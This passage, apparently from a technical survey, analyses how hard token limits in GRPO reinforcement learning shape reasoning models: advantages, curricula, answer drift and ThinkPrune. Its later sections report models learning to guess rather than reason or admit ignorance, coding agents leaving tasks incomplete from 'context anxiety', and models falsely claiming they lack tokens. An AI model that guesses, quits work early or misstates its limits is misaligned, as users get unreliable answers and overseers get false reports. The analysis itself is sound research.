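Cutting the average response from 8,000 tokens to 6,500 adds 0.239 to the reward, while cutting it from 5,000 to 3,500 adds only 0.015. The pressure to write less therefore continues until the average is some way below the limit, which leaves a safety margin, and then fades. With a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, every cut of 1,500 tokens would add 0.075, however short the responses already were. The pressure also varies by problem because some problems need far more tokens than others.

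Original GRPO adds its own small length bias below the limit because it divides each response's loss by its length. If two correct responses have 500 and 3,900 tokens, it pushes each token of the shorter one 7.8 times as strongly. Fatemi and colleagues prove a version of this for the first token of each response. A token-level loss removes the bias, so length below the limit affects neither the reward nor the weight of each token in the update.

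The response lengths in *PAEC* are consistent with a pressure to write less that fades during training. Responses became shorter early in training for every method the paper compared. Later, when few responses were cut off, they lengthened slightly again for the methods designed to keep the model's choices varied.

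## How the pressure varies with the difficulty of the problem

Trainers usually apply one length limit to every problem, although some problems need several times as much text as others. *The Halt Vector* (2026), a study of ways to shorten reasoning, found that correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on its easy training problems and 7,400 on its hard ones. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of training under a hard length limit, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,999 tokens on MATH problems and 13,241 on the 2024 AIME. A limit of 8,000 tokens would cut off this model's typical AIME response but not its typical MATH response.

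Difficulty also affects which responses the limit cuts off. Fatemi and colleagues compared the lengths of correct and incorrect responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. On MATH-500, correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and incorrect ones 11,519, so a limit of 8,000 would mostly cut off responses that would have been wrong anyway. On the AIME, correct responses averaged 7,462 tokens, so the same limit would probably cut off many correct responses too.

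*Sample More to Think Less* (2025) sorted a GRPO-trained model's responses to hard problems into quarters by length. Accuracy was 83% in the shortest quarter, which averaged 12,719 tokens, and lowest in the longest quarter, which averaged 23,834 tokens and was 60% accurate. A limit of 20,000 tokens would have given zero reward to many of the correct answers in the longest quarter.

A problem can also be hard for reasons unrelated to length, such as needing an idea the model doesn't have. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised its response limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens to check whether the limit was distorting its difficulty labels. The share of responses cut off fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of problems selected by difficulty barely changed. The sets selected at the two limits had an overlap of 0.90, where 1 means identical, which is about the same as the 0.88 between two evaluations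 at the same limit. Even the lower limit cut off fewer than a tenth of responses, so this result may not hold for runs where the limit cuts off half of them.

### The advantage at each level of difficulty

When the limit does stop some of a problem's responses, GRPO's comparison within the group determines how strongly the update reacts. Suppose that every response that finishes is correct, so that all failures are cut-offs. If a share *s* of the group succeeds, the mean reward is *s* and the standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)). The advantages are then

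$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad A_{\text{cut-off}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

The table gives the values for groups of 16. Its last column shows the strength of the whole group's update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this strength equals the standard deviation of the rewards. The update is that standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the two average gradients, successes minus failures. Their proof leaves out the division by response length.

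| Responses that finish, of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each cut-off | Strength of the group's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

When 14 responses succeed, the problem can clearly be solved within the length limit, and the two cut-off responses probably rambled or repeated themselves. Each gets a large penalty, which seems appropriate.

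When one of the 16 responses succeeds and the other 15 are cut off, the penalties add up to 3.87, the same total as the reward, but they are split among 15 responses while the reward all goes to one. That response may have found an unusually direct method or may have guessed. Original GRPO also divides by response length, which widens the difference. If the successful response has 1,000 tokens and the limit is 4,000, the push on each of its tokens is 60 times as strong as the push on each token of a cut-off response.

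A lone success has the largest advantage in the table, but its group's update is only about half as strong as that of an evenly split group. Some researchers propose dropping the division by the standard deviation, which would weaken the lone success's update further. Each group's update strength would then be the square of its value in the table, or 0.06 for a lone success and 0.25 for an even split. The division therefore matters most for problems whose reasoning traces almost never or almost always fit within the limit.

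A group of responses that all get the same reward gives no update, so the limit exerts no direct pressure at either extreme of difficulty. If every response to a problem runs over the limit, by any amount, the problem doesn't affect training until a response happens to finish with the right answer.

The chance that a group of responses produces no update depends on *s*, the model's true success rate on the problem. Bay and Yearick give this chance as *s*^*G* + (1 − *s*)^*G* for a group of *G* responses. The figures below use this formula for groups of 16 and average the strength of the update over all possible groups.

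| True success rate | Groups with no update | Average strength of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 85% | 0.04 |
| 5% or 95% | 44% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.003% | 0.48 |

On average, the pressure on a problem with a 1% success rate is about a twelfth of the pressure on one with a 50% rate. For the 1% problem, it comes in rare, concentrated updates, each based on one or two responses. Larger groups would make it steadier. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a success rate of 5%, a group needs 69 responses to achieve 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, compared with 11 responses at a rate of 50%.

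These rare updates are also biased. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that on hard problems, groups that produce an update give correct responses too small an advantage and may penalize incorrect ones too much. If the true success rate is 1%, a group of 16 still needs at least one success to produce an update, so its mean reward is at least 6.25%. Compared with this inflated mean, the success looks less exceptional than it is and the failures look worse. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. When a hard problem requires reasoning close to the length limit, sound traces that are truncated therefore get a somewhat larger penalty than the model's true success rate justifies.

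A penalty for drifting from the reference model can still affect training when all the advantages are zero. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO with such a penalty to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve. The outcome reward gave no signal, yet the responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller drift penalty. This is an extreme case, because the run contained nothing else to learn from. In an ordinary batch, other problems provide most of the update. Some systems also have no drift penalty.

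### Groups with no signal in practice

Groups that provide no training signal are common even when length isn't the main obstacle. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update, based on recorded success rates on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. In the pool that *The Halt Vector* used, the model solved 57% of problems on all eight attempts and 17% on none.

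A tight limit increases the number of groups in which every response gets zero reward. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 4,000 tokens. This limit was about the model's average response length on MATH and less than a third of its average on the AIME. At the start of training, all 16 responses got zero reward on nearly half of the problems, mainly because they all exceeded the limit. In the middle and later stages, the share of problems with all 16 responses correct rose to nearly 40%.

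Early updates come mostly from easy problems, because groups in which every response scores zero remove the hard problems from those updates. Most of the remaining groups come from problems the model can already solve at least some of the time in under 4,000 tokens, and for many of these, success depends on whether the response finishes. The model therefore learns a lot about being brief and little about solving harder problems. Because it uses the same parameters for every problem, this training can also shorten its work on hard problems, even before any group from a hard problem produces an update.

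Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of the all-correct groups to overfitting to short answers. In a run that kept these groups, the average response length leveled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. But when all 16 responses in a group are correct, each has zero advantage, so the group can't reward brevity directly. More likely, these groups take up places in the batch that could have gone to harder problems, including some on which a longer response would earn more reward. Part of the gap may also come from the model leaving a safety margin below the limit.

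When Liu and colleagues adopted DAPO's practice of discarding groups whose responses all received the same reward, one of several changes in their training recipe, responses first became shorter and then gradually lengthened to use more of the limit. This supports the idea that the mix of problems in the batch affects how short responses become. But discarding those groups also gave each update more groups with a usable signal, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

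One possible remedy is to give each problem its own limit. *The Halt Vector* tested this on recorded responses, using a reward for short correct answers. With a single length target for all problems, about 52% of problems gave no signal. When each problem's target was the 30th percentile of its own correct answers' lengths, only about 1% gave none. But a usable signal evidently does not guarantee a better model. In training, a single penalty for all problems did better than every version with separate targets, and responses became only slightly shorter.

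### Repeated guesses under a limit

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) examine what a model fails to learn when its token limit in training is too low. They wanted models that keep improving when given more tokens at test time than in training. They argue that this requires in-context exploration, in which the model tries an approach, checks the result and tries another within one response.

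One theory starts by treating reasoning as a series of independent guesses, each of which fails with probability *p*. It assumes that the model always recognizes a correct answer and stops there. With room for *k* guesses, the model fails only if they all fail, which has probability *p*^*k*. Training can reduce this probability by improving each guess, which lowers *p*, or by getting the model to make more guesses, which raises *k*.

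A length limit caps *k*, and the cost depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose each guess takes 400 tokens, including the check.

| Chance that one guess fails | Solved within 4,000 tokens (10 guesses) | Solved within 8,000 tokens (20 guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% | 88% |
| 99% | 10% | 18% |

Doubling the limit barely changes the success rate on the easiest problem but nearly doubles it on the hardest. If *k* can't grow, the success rate on the hardest problem can improve only if each guess is more likely to be correct.

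Setlur and colleagues tested this idea in a small simulation with 100 possible actions, one of them correct, and an extra action for stopping. The policy initially tended strongly to stop early. Under GRPO, with a limit of 100 actions, its average run grew from 15 to 45 actions. Once the policy was finding the correct action often enough, it learned to choose it directly, and its runs became shorter again. When the researchers removed the penalties for failed runs but kept the rewards for successful ones, neither run length nor reward increased. They did not see the final shortening in real language models, for which a direct route to the answer is much harder to find.

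The penalties lengthen the runs because they make stopping after a failure less likely. In a language model, they make the end marker less likely only when a wrong answer finishes within the limit. A failed problem can therefore push the model toward more exploration if the wrong answers finish, and toward less if they are cut off.

Their first language-model experiments used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A correct combination is hard to find but can be checked with one line of arithmetic. In one published trace, the model lists 24 numbered steps, most of them failed attempts, before it finds an equation that works.

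In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Countdown puzzles with three to six numbers, under limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Higher limits produced longer responses and better scores. Models trained at 512 and 1,024 tokens also kept improving when the test limit was 8 to 16 times the training limit. A limit of 512 tokens would be far too low for most competition mathematics, but it leaves room for several attempts at a Countdown puzzle. The effect of a limit depends on how many attempts it allows, which varies with the task.

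### Training limits on mathematics

For mathematics, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the competition dataset that Liu and colleagues used. They split its problems evenly into easy, medium and hard by how well a 32-billion-parameter model solved them.

Setlur and colleagues first trained models on only the easy problems and varied the training token limit. The model trained at 4,000 tokens was the best when tested at 4,000, but it gained nothing when the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000, and it tended to stop early with a wrong answer. When tested at 16,000 tokens, the model trained at 16,000 did worse than the model trained at 8,000. They attribute this to noisier updates, since one reward has to account for many more tokens. Training at 8,000 gave the best results as the test limit increased.

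Setlur and colleagues then held the training limit at 8,000 tokens and varied the difficulty of the problems. The model trained only on easy problems scored highest on the 2025 AIME when allowed 32,000 tokens. Adding medium and hard problems to the training set shortened responses and lowered this score, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. According to Setlur and colleagues, typical responses to the hard problems didn't fit within 8,000 tokens, so training penalized exploration from the start and the model learned to give its best early guess.

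The ranking reversed in tests at the training limit on an even mix of easy, medium and hard problems. The model trained on all three levels got 58.9% right, and the model trained only on easy problems got 54.3%. Including hard problems under a tight limit was therefore better for a model that would face the same limit in use, and worse only for a model that would later have a longer limit. This fits Pardo and colleagues' distinction between a time limit that belongs to the task and one that exists only for training.

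The AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in score are unreliable. The shorter responses are stronger evidence because they match what the theory predicts.

### Raising difficulty and limit together

The remedy in e3 is a coupled curriculum, which raises the difficulty of the problems and the length limit at the same time. Training begins with easy problems under a short limit and moves to harder problems under a longer one. At each stage, Setlur and colleagues choose the smallest limit *B* that satisfies

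$$J(2B) \le 1.2 \times J(B)$$

where *J*(*B*) is the current model's performance on that stage's problems when it can use *B* tokens. In other words, doubling the limit should improve performance by no more than a fifth. They also set a minimum, such as the model's average response length on those problems. The aim is for most responses to finish, while some longer ones can still earn a reward. The factor of 1.2 is a rule of thumb.

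Training on Countdown began with puzzles of three and four numbers and a limit of 256 tokens. The second stage used puzzles of seven numbers, for which the rule set the limit at 1,024 tokens. This coupled curriculum outperformed both a curriculum that changed only the limit and training without a curriculum.

In another Countdown experiment, one model trained on three-number puzzles and then on six-number puzzles, with a limit of 1,024 tokens throughout. A second model had a limit of 256 tokens in the first stage, and it did better on the six-number puzzles. The first model had learned to make many shallow attempts because it had plenty of room on the easy puzzles. It kept making attempts that were too short for the six-number puzzles, which need five equations instead of two. A short limit early in training can therefore help if the problems are easy enough to solve within it.

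For mathematics, the first stage used easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the second used medium and hard problems with a limit of 16,000. After the first stage, the model performed more than 10% better on the second-stage problems with 16,000 tokens than with 8,000, so it could already use the extra tokens. The final model answered 43.8% of 2025 AIME questions correctly, up from 35.5% for Qwen3-1.7B before this training. On the 2025 HMMT, another mathematics competition, it improved from 22.2% to 24.7%.

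Setlur and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct. This rate rose from 65.2% to 67.2% on the AIME and from 54.9% to 56.1% on the HMMT. They take the rise as a sign that the model found new solutions rather than only producing its old ones more consistently. But the gains are small, and much of the improvement on single attempts may still come from greater consistency. The baseline is the model before training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of further training of any kind.

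### Models that verify poorly

The theory assumes that the model can recognize a correct answer. If it can't tell which of its guesses are correct and picks one at random, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p* however many it makes. Extra tokens then help only if they make each guess more likely to be correct, and a short limit lowers the success rate much less.

Setlur and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers without a calculator. Checking a product is about as hard as computing it, and the model rarely checked its answers before this training. Raising the limit on response length during training from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens improved its scores, but raising it to 4,096 added little. Test limits up to 16 times as high improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Removing the penalties for wrong answers had little effect on accuracy or how often the model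 checked its work.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on multiplication traces in which stronger models checked each intermediate step, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time the responses grew longer, and the model checked more often and kept improving at higher test limits. The contrast supports their claim that longer traces are useful because of verification. But the traces also contained correct worked multiplications, so the model may have improved at multiplying as well as checking.

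*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) reports related evidence from training that directly rewards longer responses. The responses quickly covered more distinct reasoning states, but the number of new states relative to length fell at first. Accuracy improved later, as the model learned to use the additional tokens. Extra tokens seem to help only when a model can use them productively or learn to.

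Many open models apparently gain little from very long traces. Setlur and colleagues tested ten reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 2025 AIME and found that accuracy generally leveled off at around 16,000 tokens, with only minor gains at 32,000. Their own training also stopped benefiting from longer responses at some point, because the model began to repeat earlier parts of its trace.

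A tight limit is therefore likely to do the most damage on hard problems whose answers are easy to check, such as Countdown puzzles or programs the model can trace on small examples. If the model can't judge its own attempts, the limit may remove little useful exploration. The rule for choosing *B* would also select a short limit for such a model, since doubling the limit barely improves its performance. That would save computation but leave the model little room to learn to check its work.

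## Why answering early can pay more than thinking on

A model partway through a trace can give the best answer it has so far or keep working. Let *q* be the probability that an immediate answer is correct. If the model keeps working, let *s* be the probability that it finishes before the length limit, and *r* the probability that its answer is then correct. When wrong answers and cut-off responses both score zero, answering now earns *q* on average and continuing earns *s* × *r*. Answering now therefore pays more whenever

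$$q > s \times r$$

Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and a trace on a competition problem has used 7,500. An answer guessed from a pattern in the small cases would be right 20% of the time. A full derivation would be right 90% of the time, but only 15% of such traces would finish one before the limit. The expected reward is therefore 0.20 for answering now and 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 for continuing. Without a limit, continuing would have an expected reward of 0.90. The two choices break even when the chance of finishing equals the guess's accuracy divided by the derivation's accuracy, which here is 0.20/0.90, or about 22%.

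The guess is wrong 80% of the time, while continuing produces a wrong answer only 1.5% of the time and no answer 85% of the time. Someone who might act on a wrong answer could well prefer continuing, but both failures earn the same reward.

Under a hard limit, extra reasoning is penalized only if it displaces an answer. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) shows this for a model that solves several problems in one response with a shared limit. If more work on one problem raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points and displaces nothing, the expected number of correct answers rises by 0.1. If the same work displaces a later answer that would have been right half the time, the expected number has a net fall of 0.4. When a response covers a single problem, extra reasoning can displace only the answer to that problem.

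### Other scores for wrong and unfinished answers

If a wrong answer scores *w* and a cut-off response scores *c*, the two expected rewards are

$$\text{answer now: } q + (1-q)w \qquad \text{continue: } s\,[\,r + (1-r)w\,] + (1-s)c$$

The table applies these formulas to the same example.

| Wrong answer | Cut-off response | Answer now | Continue | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.135 | Answer now |
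| −1 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.12 | Continue |
| 0 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.715 | Answer now |
| −1 | −1 | −0.60 | −0.73 | Answer now |

Penalizing wrong answers but not cut-offs makes guessing less rewarding, and a penalty of about 0.08 would be enough to make thinking on the better choice here. But a model that can't solve a problem then gets a higher reward by writing until it hits the limit than by answering.

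Penalizing cut-offs but not wrong answers has the opposite effect, increasing the guess's lead from 0.065 to 0.915. Tan and colleagues used these scores before their adjustments. In the last row, cut-offs and wrong answers both score −1, and the choice is the same as when both score zero.

The calculation also changes if the verifier can find a correct answer in an unfinished trace. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a model on grade-school mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens, and used extra steps to recover correct answers from 31.8% of the cut-off responses. At that rate, the expected reward for continuing in the example would rise by 0.85 × 0.318 to about 0.41, which is more than the guess would earn. With a limit of 128 tokens, almost no cut-off response contained an answer to recover.

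### Admitting ignorance

A response that ends with "I don't know" also scores zero because it contains no correct answer. Any guess with some chance of being right does better on average, even a one-in-a-thousand guess at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines shortcuts on science benchmarks, similarly conjectures that models learn to guess and then check because this "strictly dominates giving up" under a final-answer reward. It does not claim to have shown that training causes the behavior.

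Admitting ignorance could earn more reward than guessing only if the verifier detected the admission and scored it above a wrong answer. If a wrong answer scored −1 and an admission scored 0, guessing would have a higher expected reward only when *q* was above one half.

### When the model can't see the limit

To time a guess well, a model needs to know how many tokens it has left. Suppose it can't tell whether a trace has used 3,000 tokens or 7,500, and its other estimates are the same in both cases. It would certainly finish from 3,000 tokens, but only 15% of the time from 7,500. If 95% of these traces are at 7,500, the average chance of finishing is about 19%, which is below the break-even point of 22%. The model then does better by guessing every time than by always continuing, even though the traces at 3,000 tokens would have reached a 90% success rate if continued. If only 80% are at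 7,500, the average rises to 32%, and the model does better by always continuing, even near the limit.

Training can lead a model to track its token use. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes experiments that put a token budget in the prompt and changed the reward to favor responses within it. Some traces then checked whether the reasoning still fit the budget. But a reward for staying under the budget also produced very short responses, which the paper calls unhelpful. Such a reward favors brevity whether or not the answer is correct, so it resembles the third row of the table more than a plain zero for truncated responses.

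### Selection without calculation

Training can favor the guess without the model estimating *q*, *s* or *r*. Suppose that, at the point in the example, half of a very large group of responses guess and half continue. The mean reward is 0.1675 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so guesses have an average advantage of +0.087 and continuations have one of −0.087. Each update makes guessing slightly more likely in similar contexts. The habit can also sustain itself, because a model that rarely finishes long derivations gets little of the practice that would raise *r*.

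This pressure may be too diffuse to teach a model exactly where to stop. In *The Halt Vector*, shorter responses had consistently higher advantages, with correlations between advantage and length of −0.9 to −0.99, yet the models trained with per-problem budgets wrote about as much as the control. The paper attributes this to giving a single reward for a 5,000-token trace, which spreads the credit for stopping over thousands of tokens. However, those runs used a length-based reward, and a zero at a hard limit gives a much sharper signal when many responses are cut off.

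### Repetition, checks and guesses

A shorter trace can be better or worse, depending on what the model left out. In the counting problem, the model might skip recounting the multiples of 15 a third time, skip testing the method on the numbers up to 30, or write down 466 because that is the latest number in the trace.

Dropping repetition raises *s* without changing *r*, so the model gains with or without a limit. Dropping checks also raises *s* but usually lowers *r*, so the average reward can rise even though the model is less accurate when it has enough tokens to finish. Guessing skips the derivation and earns an average reward of *q*.

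Since all of these changes reduce the average length and the cut-off rate, other measurements have to tell them apart.

| Measurement | Less repetition | Fewer checks | More guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on finished responses to the same problem | Same or higher | Somewhat lower | Much lower |
| Accuracy with a much larger limit, compared with the model before training | Same or higher | Somewhat lower | Much lower |
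| Effect of adding wrong options to a multiple-choice question | Little change | Small drop | Large drop |
| Stated reasoning | Supports the answer | Supports it but leaves it unchecked | Does not support it |

These are expectations rather than sharp boundaries, and a single training run can produce all three changes.

Accuracy on finished responses is the easiest thing to measure, but a change in which problems the model finishes can distort it. This may have happened in the Skywork run. In the 512-token test in *The Coupling Tax*, the model was right on 99.0% of the responses it finished, probably largely because the problems it finished were the easy ones. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore counts correct, incorrect and interrupted responses separately and records when each response ended. Comparing these three counts on the same problems before and after training removes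 most of the distortion.

Giving a model a much larger token limit shows whether its responses were running out of room or stopping too soon. If the model answers prematurely and ends its response, the extra tokens go unused, as happened with Setlur and colleagues' model trained at 4,000 tokens.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to reason about decisions and penalized length beyond a soft budget. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but reduced accuracy on one test to 52.9%. With no length penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, even though about a third of the traces failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. The 512-token budget evidently removed some useful reasoning, but the accuracy figures alone can't show whether the model had dropped checks or started guessing.

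### Guess rates on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make guessing much more attractive. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time without any reasoning, which beats the 0.135 for continuing in the example. If the limit encourages guessing, a model trained on four-option questions should shorten its reasoning more than one trained on the same questions without options.

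*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance of picking the right option after flawed reasoning as a mixture of two things, random guessing and a preference for the right option that doesn't come from sound reasoning. With *n* options, a weight λ on random guessing and a preference *b*, that gives

$$P = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,b$$

Adding wrong options lowers the first term. Plausible ones can also lower the second by drawing the model away from the correct choice.

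Adding answer options to multiple-choice questions can help show how much of a model's score on short responses comes from random guessing. Suppose the model gets 40% of four-option questions right. If it solves 20% and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is 0.20 + 0.80/4 = 40%, which falls to 0.20 + 0.80/10 = 28% with ten options. If it solves 40% and never guesses right by luck, its score stays at 40%. The score would also fall little if the model's guesses strongly favored the right option, so this test can miss guesses based on remembered facts or clues in the wording.

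### Reasoning that supports the answer

A more direct check is to interrupt a trace at different points, force an answer and see how often it is right. This estimates *q* as the trace develops. *The Halt Vector* did this on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Forced answers were correct 16% of the time with no reasoning, and 86% of the time at the point where the paper judged that the model had reached its answer. The model would therefore be guessing if it answered at the start, but by the later point its reasoning would mostly support the answer. An earlier version of the test checked only for the first token of the correct answer, and it counted the model as successful before the model had done any reasoning.

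The clearest example of reasoning disappearing comes from outside mathematics. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from recent activity. The report warns that an output may be short because the shopper's intent is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular search without using the input. The team trained versions of the model from the same starting point with different rewards, three of which appear here.

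| Reward | Outputs with visible reasoning | Median reasoning length (tokens) | Quality of predicted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 97.0% | 62 | 73.2% |
| Quality minus a length penalty for every output | 0.2% | 0 | 64.8% |
| Length cost applied only to outputs of good quality | 98.5% | 14 | 78.6% |

The quality of the version in the second row reached 72.8% with a median of six tokens of reasoning, then fell as the reasoning vanished. A language model graded the searches without seeing how long the reasoning was. It rated their wording higher than that of the quality-only version, at 0.81 against 0.76, but their grounding in the shopper's behavior fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which a check on fluency would have missed.

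At one stage, this version wrote a single token before its prediction. Replacing that token with a randomly shuffled one barely changed the quality, while deleting it lowered the quality by 11 points. The token apparently marked where to answer and carried no reasoning. But very short traces can contain real reasoning, since a median of 14 tokens was enough for the best quality in the experiment (third row).

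However, RecGPT's length penalty was soft and rewarded every token saved. The result shows that pressure for brevity can lead a model to guess instead of reason, but it may overstate the risk from a hard limit.

The evidence for hard limits is more indirect. It consists of the early wrong answers that Setlur and colleagues observed, the drop in the Skywork run, and the loss of self-checking phrases in ThinkPrune, though that loss could reflect fewer checks rather than guessing. The arithmetic makes it plausible that the zero itself teaches models to guess, but there is still no direct evidence, because none of these experiments changed only the score for a cut-off response and then measured how well the reasoning supported the answers.

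### Answer drift

Stopping sooner can also make a model more accurate. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) study "answer drift", which they define as a trace whose last stated answer is wrong although an earlier one was right. In the counting problem, a model might reach 400, start a recount, forget to subtract the shared multiples and finish with 466.

Their examples from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, before further training, include a related failure. On one AIME problem, the model found the correct answer, 279, then repeatedly wrote that it needed to verify it and ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. This isn't drift by the strict definition, because the last answer in the trace was still correct, but any rule that requires a finished response would score it zero.

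Lee and colleagues found that the model's responses to hard problems fell into two clusters. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, and those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. Stopping the long ones at 2,000 tokens would not necessarily have made them correct, since many had probably not found the answer by then. Comparing responses of similar length is more informative. Among the shortest fifth of responses to AIME problems, incorrect ones recomputed the same quantities about three times as often as correct ones.

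Drift may be uncommon. In *The Halt Vector*, 6.6% of responses reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Rechecking can also correct mistakes, and whether it raises the score overall depends on the length limit. Suppose the first stated answer is right in 70 of 100 traces, and a recheck fixes 10 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones. The recheck raises the score to 75. If the limit cuts off a tenth of the traces during the recheck, regardless of whether they were right, the score falls to 67.5, which is lower than the 70 from stopping at the first answer.

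Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't separate good rechecks from bad ones. Lee and colleagues' method, DASH, splits the trace wherever the model states an answer. Segments that end in a correct answer get a positive advantage, and segments that end in a wrong one get a negative advantage. The positive advantage shrinks if the model only confirms its previous answer.

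Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, DASH raised accuracy from 56.95% to 57.48% with GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% with Dr. GRPO, the variant that drops the divisions by response length and standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, however, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO barely changed response length, which suggests that the benefit came from using tokens better rather than using fewer.

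A model trained with a plain bonus for shorter correct responses had about the same average accuracy as GRPO, but it scored 58.5% on the 2024 AIME, below both GRPO (61.8%) and the untrained model (60.5%). Lee and colleagues attribute the lower AIME score to a weaker ability to recover from wrong intermediate answers.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes scoring the answer at several points in the trace. The reward rises when extra tokens turn a wrong answer into a right one and falls when they do the reverse, which directly targets drift. But because an early correct answer also gets a higher reward, the method may encourage early guesses unless the verifier also checks the reasoning.

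### Agents that finish early

AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, face a similar limit in the context window, which is the total amount of text a model can take into account at once. A long task can fill it. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the new Anthropic model, used in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to believe its context was almost full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

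Reminders in the prompt helped only when Cognition placed them at both the beginning and the end. Cognition got better results by turning on a context window of one million tokens but using at most 200,000 of them, which made the model work normally. This is good evidence that the apparent amount of room mattered, because the amount the agent could use stayed small.

Anthropic reports the same tendency in Sonnet 4.5. The tendency was strong enough that its engineers periodically cleared the context and handed the work to a fresh agent. They found that a later model, Opus 4.5, largely lacked the tendency, and they stopped the resets. Neither company identifies a cause in training.

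The inequality is one possible explanation for why agents finish early. An agent that wraps up early may still pass the tests on its work, while one that runs out of context may leave nothing to grade. If training scored running out of context as zero, it could have favored finishing early. But this link is a conjecture. Penalties for cost or time could produce the same habit, and *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* suggests instead that models try to meet the standards they guess a grader has.

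*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured a related behavior in six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks. In some failures, a model abandoned the puzzle and claimed it lacked the capacity or tokens, although every puzzle fit within the model's limit. These made up 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model that worried the two companies. The puzzle and the long coding tasks may therefore bring out different problems.

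With the model and number of disks held constant, responses that expressed this worry were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. Models that expressed it overestimated their token use by about 24%, and those that didn't underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after each response had ended, so they can't tell whether a bad estimate caused the model to give up. Correct responses that expressed the worry were also 54% longer, whereas committing to an answer early should make them shorter.

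Giving cut-off responses zero reward doesn't explain these refusals well. A model that gives up on a puzzle without answering also gets zero under an outcome reward, so training would push it toward guessing or trying again.

Igbinedion and colleagues also fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on correct solutions that didn't express the worry. On puzzles with seven disks, a size not included in that training, the rate of expressed worry fell from 0.63 to 0.34. With five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. When they trained on all correct solutions, including those that expressed the worry, accuracy with five disks fell to 46.7%. Training on correct solutions can thus reinforce a harmful habit, and an outcome reward can't filter it out.

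## ThinkPrune: lowering the limit in rounds

ThinkPrune deliberately uses a length limit to shorten a model's reasoning. Hou and colleagues released the method in April 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that December. They take a model that already writes long reasoning traces, continue its reinforcement learning under a limit far below its usual response length, and then lower the limit in rounds. They borrowed the idea of rounds from a technique that removes a neural network's parameters a few at a time. The reward is the clipped correctness reward described earlier, so only the limit pushes the model to write shorter responses.

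### The procedure

The training set has 2,470 problems from past AIME and AMC competitions. The steps are:

1. Measure the original model's accuracy on the AIME problems of 2022 and 2023, which serve as a validation set. Set a floor at 90% of that accuracy.
2. Set the length limit to 4,000 tokens, and add an instruction to each training problem that the output should be within that number.
3. Train with GRPO and the clipped reward, using a batch size of 128 and 16 responses per problem.
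4. Evaluate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) as training proceeds. Hou and colleagues evaluated one every 20 steps.
5. Discard the checkpoints below the floor, and keep the one with the shortest average response.
6. Start again from that checkpoint with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and then once more with 2,000.

If the batch size counts problems, each step uses 2,048 responses and one pass through the training set takes about 19 steps, roughly the interval between evaluations. The floor is set relative to the original model in every round. If each round could instead lose 10% relative to the previous one, the total loss could reach 27% over three rounds.

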